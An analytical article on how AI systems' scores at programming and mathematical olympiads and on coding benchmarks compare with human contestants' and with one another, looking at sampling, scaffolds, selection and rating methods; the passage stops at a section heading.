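In July 2026 an OpenAI system competed in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for 12 of the world's best programmers. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

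Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model with a small harness that let it use more compute at test time. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and had no internet access. Minaiev also said the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

The timing of the solutions gives some idea of what the extra computing achieved. In earlier tests, the system had usually solved whole contests quickly. This time it solved three problems quickly, but after two hours it had made several failed attempts at the other two. No human had solved more than one problem by then, so the system would have been ahead if the contest had ended at that point. It solved one of the remaining problems after about three hours and the other later. Those last two solutions came from continued work, but it is unclear from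 the reports how much of that work was new samples, longer reasoning or revision after a rejected submission.

OpenAI also won the heuristic division, where programs compete for the best score on an open-ended task. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. A year earlier, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten-hour contest but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. After the 2026 contest, Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score.

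Choosing which program to submit is usually much easier in a heuristic contest, because a system can run its programs on test cases, calculate their scores and keep the best one. In the algorithm division, it often cannot confirm that a program is correct until the grader responds. OpenAI's two victories may therefore have depended on the scaffold to different degrees, even if the model was the same.

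### What training and GenCorrect each added

NVIDIA described its own systems in enough detail to follow one model through every stage. Ficek and colleagues began with Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They first trained it to imitate 1.2 million solutions, including the reasoning, written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, rewarding only programs that earned full credit. To keep the test fair, they removed the IOI 2025 and ICPC 2025 problems from the training data.

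The table shows the average result after each stage. The ICPC figures for single samples are their success rates multiplied by 12 problems.

| Stage | IOI 2025 points | ICPC 2025 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one sample | 130 | 2.0 |
| After imitating the stronger model | 280 | 5.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 6.1 |
| First round of GenCorrect | 360.6 | 8.6 |
| Last round of GenCorrect | 468.2 | 9.4 |

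When training is counted first, it added 161 of the 338 points gained at the IOI, and GenCorrect added the other 177. Neither alone would have reached the gold threshold of 438.3. The trained model averaged 291 with one sample, and the original model scored 272 even with 200 samples per problem and oracle selection.

GenCorrect's selection is crude compared with o1-ioi's. It looks for variety in the code and ranks similar programs by whether they compile, whether they look complete, how long they are and how many other samples contain exactly the same code. It doesn't run the programs on any tests. It also favours programs with a main function, although the prompt tells the model not to write one for the IOI. There may be easy improvements left.

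GenCorrect relies mainly on the grader to check programs. It records the best score so far on each subtask and puts these scores into the next prompt, along with the round's best program and three others. One of the three is the strongest program overall, another does best on the subtask with the most points still missing, and the third does well across all the unsolved subtasks. The prompt also includes an instruction to choose one unsolved subtask and work only on that.

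Suppose the best scores on a problem's three subtasks are 30 out of 30, 20 out of 20 and 0 out of 50. The model should then aim all its new programs at the last subtask, because a program that solves it adds 50 points even if it fails the other two.

This feedback also reduces the number of samples. GenCorrect needs at most 1,000 programs per problem, or 6,000 for the contest, compared with GenCluster's 195,000. It scored about 21 points more than GenCluster on the same problems, but with a different model, so the comparison does not show which scaffold is better.

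At the ICPC, where verdicts are pass or fail, GenCorrect's first round added 2.5 problems and the later rounds added only 0.8. At the IOI, the later rounds added more than the first.

### Ultra-CC at the 2026 olympiad

Ficek and colleagues then prepared Ultra-CC for IOI 2026 and ran it during the contest, before the problems became public. They followed the human contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but the system was not an official entrant and the IOI did not supervise the run. Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and Xu Qiwen of China had the best human score, 498.27, as Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) confirms.

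The team had changed both the model and the scaffold for the event. They trained Ultra-CC on solutions by GLM-5.2, another open model, because this raised its single-sample score on IOI 2025 from 50.7% to 59.4% of the maximum and made its answers about 6% shorter, which left time for more samples.

The scaffold ran four rounds of GenCorrect with 200 programs each, then a fifth with 1,000. Earlier tests showed that later rounds brought smaller gains, so the team used the remaining compute for a bigger pool and a more careful selector. Ultra-CC wrote 50 input generators and validators for each problem, and the scaffold ran every program in the last round on 100 valid inputs. A scoring script, also written by Ultra-CC, then ranked the programs for the last ten submissions.

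After the contest, the team ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. The live run scored about 14 points above that average, which Ficek and colleagues consider consistent with a benefit from their changes. But at least one standard run scored higher than the live run, so the difference could easily be chance.

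The five runs also show that luck still has a large effect on the score when a system generates 1,000 programs per problem. The best and worst runs differed by 50.8 points, more than the live system's 37-point lead over Xu. At least one run scored slightly less than Xu, although the average was about 23 points higher.

Ficek and colleagues did not report a single-sample score on the 2026 problems, so the scaffold's share of the 535.4 points is unknown. The 2025 results suggest it was large. On those problems, an earlier version of Ultra-CC scored 304 with one sample and 502 with GenCorrect.

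### Why a less accurate model could score more

For the live run, the team deliberately made Ultra-CC less accurate by compressing its weights from 16 bits each to a format that uses mostly 4 bits, so that the chips had less data to move for each token. They also used multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks the guesses together.

These changes lowered the single-sample score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8%, a loss of about 40 points out of 600. They also raised each chip's output 3.7-fold, from 199 to 737 tokens per second. Compression caused most of the loss in score. With other settings unchanged, multi-token prediction doubled the speed and lowered the score by only 0.6 percentage points.

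Trading some accuracy for speed makes sense for a system that draws hundreds of samples. Suppose the uncompressed model solves a hard subtask in 1% of its samples and can draw 50 samples in the time available. It then has a 39.5% chance of finding a solution. If compression lowers the success rate in the same proportion as the overall score, to about 0.89%, the faster model can draw 185 samples in the same time and has an 81% chance. Its success rate per sample could fall as low as 0.27% before the slower model became the better choice.

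Compression would hardly matter on easy subtasks, because a model that succeeds in 80% of its samples instead of 90% will still almost certainly solve the subtask within ten attempts. The loss would matter if the model were run only once.

This reasoning assumes that compression does not hurt the model much more on the hardest subtasks than on average. The compressed model's coverage with many samples would have tested this assumption, but Ficek and colleagues did not publish it. A larger pool also requires a selector that can find the few good programs in it, which may be another reason the team added generated tests in the last round.

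With one sample, the compressed version of Ultra-CC averaged about 317 points on IOI 2025, compared with about 396 for GLM-5.2, whose solutions it had learned from. The team's choice of Ultra-CC makes sense only given the scaffold and the time limit.

### Why the contributions do not add up

The share of points a scaffold contributes depends on which model it runs. The results for Nano-CC on IOI 2025 before and after training show this, and the selector doesn't complicate the comparison because the scores for 200 samples assume oracle selection.

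| | One sample | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 130 | 272 |
| After training | 291 | 461 |

Training adds 161 points with one sample and 189 with 200. Repeated sampling adds 142 points for the original model and 170 for the trained one. If the two effects were independent, the trained model with 200 samples would score 433, which is the original model's one-sample score of 130 plus 161 and 142. It scored 461. The extra 28 points come from combining training with repeated sampling, and there is no natural way to assign them to either one.

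Hard subtasks can produce this kind of bonus. If training raises the chance of solving a subtask from 0.01% to 1% per sample, the single-sample score barely changes, but the chance of at least one success in 200 samples rises from 2% to 87%. On an easy subtask, where training might raise the success rate from 30% to 90% per sample, someone who draws 200 samples gains almost nothing, because the original model would have solved it anyway. The same training can therefore look more or less important than sampling, depending on how hard the contest is.

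Feedback can further increase a better model's advantage. With one sample, Ultra-CC's general version was only about 13 points ahead of Nano-CC on IOI 2025. But it gained 158 points between the first and last rounds of GenCorrect, compared with 108 for Nano-CC. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the larger model had better candidates to work with and made better use of the scores it received.

The training data make the two contributions even harder to separate. Some of the examples showed DeepSeek-V4-Flash improving an earlier solution, which is also the task in GenCorrect's later rounds. Part of the gain credited to the scaffold may therefore come from this training. Ficek and colleagues published no GenCorrect score for the untrained model, so the 177-point gain from GenCorrect is known only for the trained model.

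Many scaffolds also use the model to write tests or judge candidates. In an invented example, a weak model generates a correct program for 40% of problems and, as the judge, selects it half the time, so the system solves 20%. A stronger model generates a correct program for 60% of problems and selects it 75% of the time, so the system solves 45%.

| Who writes the programs | Weak model selects | Strong model selects |
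|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 30% |
| Strong model | 30% | 45% |

Replacing either the writer or the judge alone adds 10 percentage points, and replacing both adds 25. A developer who puts a new model into an old scaffold replaces both, and may credit the whole gain to better programming although part of it comes from better judgement. Real selectors complicate this further because a stronger model's wrong programs may be harder to recognise.

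A developer could separate the effects of writing programs and selecting them by having each of two models select from its own candidates and from the other's, then reporting all four scores. In OpenAI's ICPC system, GPT-5 wrote most of the correct programs and the experimental model selected them. OpenAI published the result for that combination, but not for GPT-5 selecting its own programs or for the experimental model working alone.

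## Is an AI system's medal comparable with a human's?

NVIDIA's Ultra-CC scored 37 points more than the best human at IOI 2026, under the same time and submission limits. But Ficek and colleagues, who built the system, caution that it and the human contestants did not have equal resources. The IOI wrote its rules for people, so they limit the unfair advantages one student could gain over another, such as extra time or outside help. They don't limit the number of parallel attempts, because a student can make only one attempt at a time.

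### What the rules hold equal

| | Human contestant at IOI 2026 | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Six | The same six |
| Time | Five hours on each of two days | The same |
| Submissions | 50 per problem | The same |
| Internet access | None | None |
| Running code during the contest | Allowed | Allowed |
| Programs written per problem | As many as one person can manage | Up to 1,800 |
| Hardware | One computer | Up to 760 GPUs (the chips that run most large models) |
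| Supervision | IOI officials | None from the IOI |

On the IOI 2025 problems, Ultra-CC averaged about 84,000 tokens per answer. At that length, 1,800 programs for each of six problems would take about 0.9 billion tokens. GenCluster used roughly 14.6 billion tokens on the same contest to write programs and rank them in a tournament. If a token is three-quarters of a word, 73,000 people reading 250 words a minute would need the contest's full ten hours to read it all.

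The rules don't limit energy either. If each chip draws one kilowatt, 760 chips use as much power as 38,000 human brains at about 20 watts each.

An AI system can also combine several models, as OpenAI's did at IOI 2025, where each human contestant works alone. At the ICPC, the members of a human team share one computer, so only one can type at a time, a limit the AI entrants did not have.

Preparation is harder to compare. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 training problems from online platforms and 16 families of competitions over the last two decades. Human contestants also practise on old problems, but at three a day they would need 20 years to work through that many. The team also used IOI 2025 to choose its settings for 2026, much as a student might use last year's paper as a mock exam.

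The lack of supervision mainly means that outsiders have to trust NVIDIA's account more. The IOI did not include the score in its official rankings. Official involvement also varied at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's statement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

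### Tao's argument about changing the format

In July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, questioned how people were interpreting AI results at the olympiad. He argued that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a tool receives and on how people report the results. He wrote that people are tempted to treat capability as a single quantity, so that a task is either within reach of current tools or not.

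To illustrate this, he imagined changing the rules for a human IMO team, which has six students and a leader who is often a professional mathematician. He said he had no single AI result in mind, but most of his changes resemble something an AI developer has done.

| Change to the human contest | Similar practice with AI |
|---|---|
| Students get days per problem, or a machine that speeds up time for them | Google's 2024 system spent up to three days on some problems |
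| The leader rewrites the problems in an easier format | People translated the 2024 problems into formal language for AlphaProof |
| Students can use calculators, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | AlphaProof worked with the proof checker Lean |
| The six students share their progress and dead ends | Gemini Deep Think combined parallel solutions in 2025 |
| The leader points students towards promising approaches | Google gave Gemini general hints about IMO problems |
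| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | MathArena's models each chose one of 32 proofs |
| A team without a good solution withdraws, and nobody hears about it | Developers can keep poor results to themselves |

Tao wrote that students who might not reliably win even a bronze medal under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these formats. Scientific American makes the same point about systems that submit only the best of several solutions. Human scores would probably rise too if several students could work separately and hand in only their best answer.

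Silent withdrawal distorts the public record even if every announced result is honest. If ten companies each had a 10% chance of a gold-medal score and announced only successes, there would be a 65% chance of at least one announcement. Readers could not tell that most of the attempts had failed.

Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and humans, unless someone other than the competing teams has chosen a controlled test method. He declined to comment on self-reported results for which the developer had not disclosed its method before the competition.

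Commenters on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* disagreed about what he meant. One thought he was saying that nobody can compare AI with humans. Another replied that he was only describing the conditions for a proper comparison. The second reading fits his posts better, because he complains about missing controls and disclosure, which developers could provide.

### Ten copies of one contestant

Suppose a student has a 20% chance of solving a certain olympiad problem. If ten copies of the student worked independently and a perfect selector chose among their answers, the chance of submitting a correct one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

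The effect is even larger over a whole contest. Suppose a contest has six problems of this difficulty, each earning full marks or nothing, and gold requires five correct solutions, as it did at the IMO in 2025. The student working alone would average 8.4 points out of 42 and win gold about once in 600 contests. The ten copies would average 37.5 points and win gold 87% of the time, though the student's mathematical ability is the same in both cases.

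This depends on good selection. If the team submitted one of the ten answers at random, its chance of solving each problem would still be 20%. A selector with 50% efficiency would raise that to about 55%. At the IOI, a team running ten copies would hardly need a selector, because it could submit each copy's program in turn and still have 40 submissions left.

The gain also depends on why the student fails four times out of five. Extra copies help if the student takes a wrong approach or makes a slip in the last ten minutes, but not if the student never learned a technique the problem requires.

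### Replies to the argument

In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Tao's objections as valid but thinks they matter mainly for comparing AI models with one another. He argues that letting an AI run many processes at once is as fair as letting people fire many neurons at once, because AI can also do this in the real world.

Human contestants also discard failed attempts. An olympiad contestant may try a dozen approaches to a problem and hand in only the one that works, and the IOI lets contestants submit 50 programs and keep the best result on each subtask. If a system's rejected candidates are seen the same way, that is a good defence of the claim that it solved the problems within the rules. But the efforts still aren't equal, because a person's failed attempts use up part of the five hours, while a system with enough chips can generate extra samples in parallel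 in almost no extra time.

Contests have never adjusted for differences in contestants' talent, training or coaching, and a student who thinks twice as fast gets the same time as everyone else. If a medal only records what an entrant achieved under the rules, then 535.4 points at IOI 2026 is a gold-medal score, whatever hardware produced it.

However, people usually infer more than that from a medal. A university can predict something about an applicant with a gold medal because earlier medallists had similar brains, worked under similar limits and went on to study similar subjects. Those medallists' careers are weak evidence of what a system that writes 1,800 programs per problem will do outside the contest.

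Someone who just needs a problem solved may not care how many drafts a system wrote, only whether the answer is right, how long it takes and how much it costs. So a system can be very useful even if its contest result required far more computing than a person has. To show that it is useful, a developer would have to publish the cost, and the user would need some way to check the answers. Google DeepMind wrote that AlphaCode 2, which drew up to a million samples per problem, was still too costly to operate at scale.

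Mowshowitz also argues that the format matters much less than Tao's example suggests. He estimates that 99.99% of high school students would almost always score zero at the IMO even with all of Tao's changes except proof assistants, internet searches and very obvious hints. If a student has a 0.001% chance of solving a problem, ten copies of that student have only a 0.01% chance. Tao was writing about students who had already qualified for the olympiad, so both could be right. A change of format might turn a weak olympiad contestant into a gold medallist but do almost nothing for an average student. The AI systems' scores were therefore impressive even if extra attempts contributed a lot to them.

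Recent single-sample results most directly address the concern about selection. Claude Opus 5, for example, earned full marks on the 2026 mathematical olympiad with one graded solution per problem.

Programming results are also high, though not yet as high for the models that Ficek and colleagues tested. Submitting one program per problem without feedback, GLM-5.2 averaged 396 points on IOI 2025 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 341, both enough for silver but not gold. On the ICPC 2025 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 8.4 correct first submissions out of 12, while the lowest-ranked team to win gold solved nine. These tests are stricter than the contests in one way, because contestants can correct a rejected program. But both models came out after the contests and might have seen the problems in training.

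These single runs are also much closer to one person's effort. GLM-5.2 averaged about 86,000 tokens per answer. Over the 100 minutes an IOI contestant has for each problem, that is roughly 640 words a minute, about four times as fast as people speak. GenCluster used about 28,000 times as many tokens per problem.

### How a rank depends on assumed time

Most comparisons with human contestants come from simulations of past contests, which require assumptions about the system's speed.

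Li and colleagues estimated AlphaCode's rank under different time penalties in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, it ranked in the top 48.4% with no time penalty and in the top 77.2% with the largest possible penalty. In one contest, its rank ranged from the top 43.6% to the top 95.7%. The submitted programs were the same in each case. AlphaCode's solving time would have depended on how many chips Google used, so more hardware could have improved its rank without any change to the model.

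Li and colleagues themselves estimated that AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%. This is closer to the favourable end of the range because both people and AlphaCode usually submitted their solutions early, especially on easier problems.

Li and colleagues also removed their limit of ten submissions per problem, which Codeforces does not impose. AlphaCode then averaged 28.8 submissions per solved problem, up from 2.4, and its average rank improved to the top 48.8%, even after penalties for wrong answers. They acknowledged that a human would not compete this way, although it followed the rules.

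A rank can also be converted into a rating. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a system for competitive programming, explains one method. It inserts the system into the standings of a past contest according to the problems solved and the penalties. It then finds the rating *r* for which

Σ_i 1 / (1 + 10^((r − R_i)/400)) = m

where R_i is the rating of human participant *i* and m is the system's place. The left side is the number of people the Elo formula expects to finish ahead of a competitor rated *r*.

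In a contest against 100 people all rated 1500, a system that came 24th would get a rating of 1700. If the developer assumed a slower running time and the system dropped to 50th, its rating would fall to 1500, though it had solved the same problems. First place would give it about 2300, the highest rating possible in this contest, because the method ignores the margin of victory.

Standard ratings can be unreliable for strong models in easy contests. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) tested models on 53 problems from Division 2, Codeforces' second-highest tier, and warned that the best models did so well that their standard ratings might be statistical outliers. It instead calculated its own ratings from eight attempts per problem, which gave Gemini 3.0 Pro a rating of 2397. It said these ratings might not be directly comparable with human ones but were useful for comparing models.

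### AlphaCode 2's disputed percentile

Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 performed better than 85% of contest entrants, placing it between the Codeforces categories Expert and Candidate Master. The company used 12 contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. In every contest, it divided each person's score by the best human score. It then averaged the results at each rank across the contests and found where AlphaCode 2's average would fall. The company assumed that the system worked from the easiest problem to the hardest and finished sampling for the last one after two hours.

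Horace He, who posts on Codeforces as Chilli, found the accounts that AlphaCode 2 had used and reconstructed the result from their public submissions. Chilli counted the wrong attempts before each accepted program, added time penalties, and looked up the rating of people with similar results. The average rating over 11 of the contests was 1630.

Chilli also objected to the choice of contests:

- Eleven of the 12 were Division 2 contests, and only one also included the top division.
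- The latest was from June, although AlphaCode 2 seems to have made its submissions in October and November.
- They were not consecutive. Google had skipped at least one contest that fell between two others it used.
- Codeforces had declared one of them unrated halfway through, so many people had probably stopped trying.

AlphaCode 2 also submitted many wrong programs. It needed seven submissions on one problem. Codeforces deducts 50 points per rejected submission by default, so the six rejections would have lowered its score by 300 points. It failed a fairly easy problem, rated 1200, despite many tries, which led Chilli to suspect that it relied on informative example tests.

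Speed could raise the AI system's rating a lot. In one contest its result matched a rating of 2196, although people rated as low as 1640 had solved the same problems more slowly. Chilli thought this advantage was somewhat fair, and calculated a second set of ratings that assumed instant submission.

The 85th percentile figure is still fairly sound despite this criticism. A rating of 1600 puts a person in the top 11% of active Codeforces participants, according to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026). The comparison with human categories is weaker. The boundary between Expert and Candidate Master is 1900, and under the Elo formula someone rated 1630 would finish ahead of someone rated 1900 only about 17% of the time.

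### Percentiles among different groups of people

AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% of entrants on average, but its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger programmers compete more often, so they make up a larger share of the entrants in a typical contest than of all recent users. Both groups are far better at programming contests than the general public.

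The choice of comparison group can make a much larger difference. According to Mowshowitz, the 35 points that OpenAI and Google scored at the 2025 IMO put them at the 92nd percentile of contestants. He also quotes Nat McAleese's estimate that about 20 of the 17 million high school students in the United States, or one in 850,000, are at gold-medal level. A headline could truthfully describe the same score as better than 92% of contestants or better than 99.999% of US high school students.

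### LiveCodeBench Pro

Some benchmarks now use the same method to compare many models with human contestants. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests. They gathered them while the contests were running, before solutions appeared online, to reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training.

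The problems were sorted by difficulty rating, the rating at which a person has a 50% chance of solving the problem. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, medium ones up to 3000, and hard ones above that. Each model's rating was then estimated from head-to-head comparisons with human participants.

In a June 2025 table of model results, the best model was OpenAI's o4-mini-high. With a single sample per problem and no tools, it solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its rating of 2116 placed it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. With tools such as a terminal and a search engine, o3 and o4-mini-high had reported ratings above 2700. By the Elo formula, someone rated 2116 would finish ahead of someone rated 2700 only about 3% of the time, so the test conditions made a large difference.

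A model and a person with the same overall rating can also have different strengths. Zheng and colleagues found that people's ratings were fairly consistent across topics, while the models' varied much more. o4-mini-high scored above 2400 on combinatorics and dynamic programming, but only around 1500 on interactive problems, where a program exchanges messages with the grader. A person with the same overall rating, 2116, would probably have done much better than the model on interactive problems and worse on combinatorics.

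o3-mini also made different mistakes from people of similar rating. In a comparison of 125 failed submissions from each, the model more often had the wrong idea for an algorithm, but it was relatively good at writing the code. Models also often failed the sample tests in the problem statement. A scaffold could catch those failures by running the tests, so the single-sample rating probably underestimates what even a very simple system could do.

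Scores have risen quickly since then. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard, updated in May 2026, lists ratings of 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2176 for GPT-5. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, fewer than 0.12% of people are rated as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ficek and colleagues later tested several open models on the benchmark. GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of the problems with one sample, and Ultra-CC solved 74.5%. They reported no ratings, so it is unclear how these models would rank against people.

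### LiveOIBench

*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares models with human contestants mainly by official results instead of ratings. The benchmark contains 403 problems from 72 contests, held by 14 informatics olympiads between 2023 and 2025, along with the official tests and the contestants' scores. With these, the researchers could add up a model's points in each contest and find its rank and medal.

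Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and the researchers counted the highest-scoring one. This oracle selection isn't always generous by olympiad standards, because IOI contestants can also combine subtask points from different programs.

GPT-5 did best, with an average rank at about the 82nd percentile and gold-medal scores in 50% of the contests. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, at its high reasoning setting, also reached gold in 50% of the contests, but its average rank was only at the 73rd percentile. It must have ranked lower than GPT-5 in some contests, which a count of gold medals does not show.

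Zou and colleagues also estimated ratings by linking contestants to their Codeforces profiles. GPT-5's estimated rating was 2414, roughly the top 1% of active Codeforces participants, although the model was only at the 82nd percentile among the olympiad contestants.

Ratings on this benchmark are consistently higher than on LiveCodeBench Pro:

| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro | LiveOIBench |
|---|---|---|
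| GPT-5 | 2176 | 2414 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1992 | 2192 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1442 | 1617 |

Taking the best of eight samples probably explains part of the gap of roughly 175 to 240 points, but the problems and the human contestants also differ. A 2400 rating on one benchmark therefore isn't equivalent to 2400 on the other, even though both use the Codeforces scale.

A newer version of *LiveOIBench*, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 34 models. GPT-5 was still the best and still below the top human medallists. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Ultra-CC has since outscored every human contestant on the IOI 2026 problems. The benchmark's latest results therefore no longer show how the strongest AI systems compare with the best young programmers.

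## Can scores from different laboratories be compared?

The ranking of NVIDIA's two programming models, Nano-CC and Ultra-CC, depends on the scaffold. The table shows the average scores Ficek and colleagues measured for them on the IOI 2025 problems.

| Setting | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per problem | 291 | 304 | Ultra-CC by 13 |
| GenCorrect, first round | 360.6 | 343.9 | Nano-CC by 17 |
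| GenCorrect, all five rounds | 468.2 | 502.0 | Ultra-CC by 34 |
| 200 samples, oracle selection | 461 | 505 | Ultra-CC by 44 |

In the last row, 200 programs per problem from Ultra-CC are worth more points than 200 from Nano-CC. But the ten that GenCorrect submitted in its first round earned 68% of those points for Ultra-CC and 78% for Nano-CC. The smaller model's lead therefore came from selection, not from better programs.

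One likely reason is that more of Ultra-CC's points come from subtasks it rarely solves. If 2% of its programs solve a subtask, a pool of 200 has a 98% chance of including a correct one, but ten random picks have only an 18% chance. Luck may also have contributed, since the first-round scores are averages of only five runs.

The number of samples can also change how models rank. Samadi and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B beat the much smaller gpt-oss-20b on IOI 2025 when each model wrote few programs per subtask, but improved less when the models wrote more. The limit on reasoning length had a similar effect. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the gpt-oss models at low limits, and the gpt-oss models overtook them at higher ones. Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens, while the others improved up to their maximum.

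In these experiments, one team ran both models and changed one setting at a time. When laboratories publish their own scores, several settings usually differ at once.

### OpenAI's o1 with one, 64 and 1,000 samples

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, gives three scores for the model on AIME 2024. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. A rival model that solved 85% with one sample would have scored 8 points below o1's highest result, despite beating o1 by 11 points when both used one sample.

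The last step, from 83% to 93%, changed both the number of samples and the selector, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

OpenAI also reported results for o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Setting | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | One sample | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Vote of 64 | 56.7% | 83.3% |
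| GPQA Diamond | One sample | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Vote of 64 | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | One sample | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | Vote of 64 | 73.7% | 68.4% |

On GPQA, o1 led by 4 points with one sample, and o1-preview led by 0.3 points with voting. A 0.3-point lead is less than one question in a set of 198. The biology scores with voting also differ by only one question, with 14 and 13 correct answers out of 19. So voting erased o1's lead, but these results don't show that o1-preview was better.

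The AIME results are much clearer. o1 with one sample scored almost 18 points higher than o1-preview with 64 samples. The unequal budgets can't explain o1's lead, because o1 had the smaller budget.

### The dispute over Grok 3

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, which had come out a week earlier, and labels the result "cons@64", meaning a majority vote among 64 samples. Grok 3's main rival, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, had scored 86.6% in MathArena's tests with one sample per problem.

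Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* describes the dispute that began when an OpenAI employee objected to the comparison.

| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Not in the comparison |

With one sample for each model, Grok 3 scored 9.3 points below o3-mini, a gap of almost three problems on the 30-problem exam. When Grok 3's answers were chosen by a vote among 64 samples and o3-mini still had one sample, Grok 3 scored 6.7 points higher, a lead of two problems. Voting also reversed the order of xAI's own models, since Grok 3 mini scored higher than Grok 3 with one sample each but lower when both used voting.

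Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI had published a chart that mixed the two kinds of score, but in that chart the older o1 had the 64 votes and still lost to o3-mini, which used one sample. xAI's chart gave the advantage of voting to the model that won.

Others in the discussion argued that comparing even two single-sample scores is fair only if the models use similar amounts of computing. A model that reasons for 60,000 tokens in one sample may use as much as one that takes a vote among six samples of 10,000 tokens.

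xAI had a better case on some other tests. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode outperformed o3-mini (high) on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

Comparisons like the one on AIME 2025 were common at the time. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* lists GPQA scores of 84.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 84.6% for Grok 3 and 79.7% for o3-mini. Claude used parallel reasoning with a budget of 64,000 tokens, Grok 3 took a vote among 64 attempts, and o3-mini ran at high effort. Because these conditions differ so much, the 0.2-point gap between Claude and Grok 3 is meaningless, and their lead of about 5 points over o3-mini might come entirely from the extra attempts.

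### Claude with and without parallel attempts

Anthropic published two scores for several of its 2025 models on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives the single-attempt scores for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* gives their scores with parallel attempts. The Opus 4.1 figures come from *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), which transcribes an Anthropic chart.

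| Model | One attempt | Parallel attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 |
| Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 79.4% | 4.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 |

Opus 4.1 solved nine more issues than Sonnet 4 with one attempt and four fewer with parallel attempts. It scored 2 points higher than Opus 4 with one attempt but no higher with parallel attempts. Differences of four or nine issues out of 500 could easily be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude that the three models were about equally good at the benchmark.

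Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* explains how the company produced the higher scores. The model makes several attempts at each issue, and the scaffold discards any that break the software project's existing tests. An internal scoring model then picks the best of the rest. Neither step uses the benchmark's hidden tests, so this is not oracle selection. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts.

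The same chart lists GPT-5 Codex, OpenAI's programming model, at 74.5%. Sonnet 4.5 is 2.7 points ahead with one attempt and 7.5 points ahead with parallel attempts. Only the smaller lead comes from similar settings, and the scaffolds still differ. Anthropic took OpenAI's scores from OpenAI's publications and from public leaderboards. For its own run, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt telling Claude to use its tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write tests before starting on the problem.

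Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the presentation of the Claude 4 results arguably misleading, because users had no access to the version with parallel attempts. It also notes that "without test-time compute" is hard to interpret for a model that may reason before it answers. Anthropic's single attempts could be long. Sonnet 4.5 had a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens, and in an earlier report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's benchmark results, Anthropic wrote that some attempts took more than 100 turns.

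### Two versions of o3

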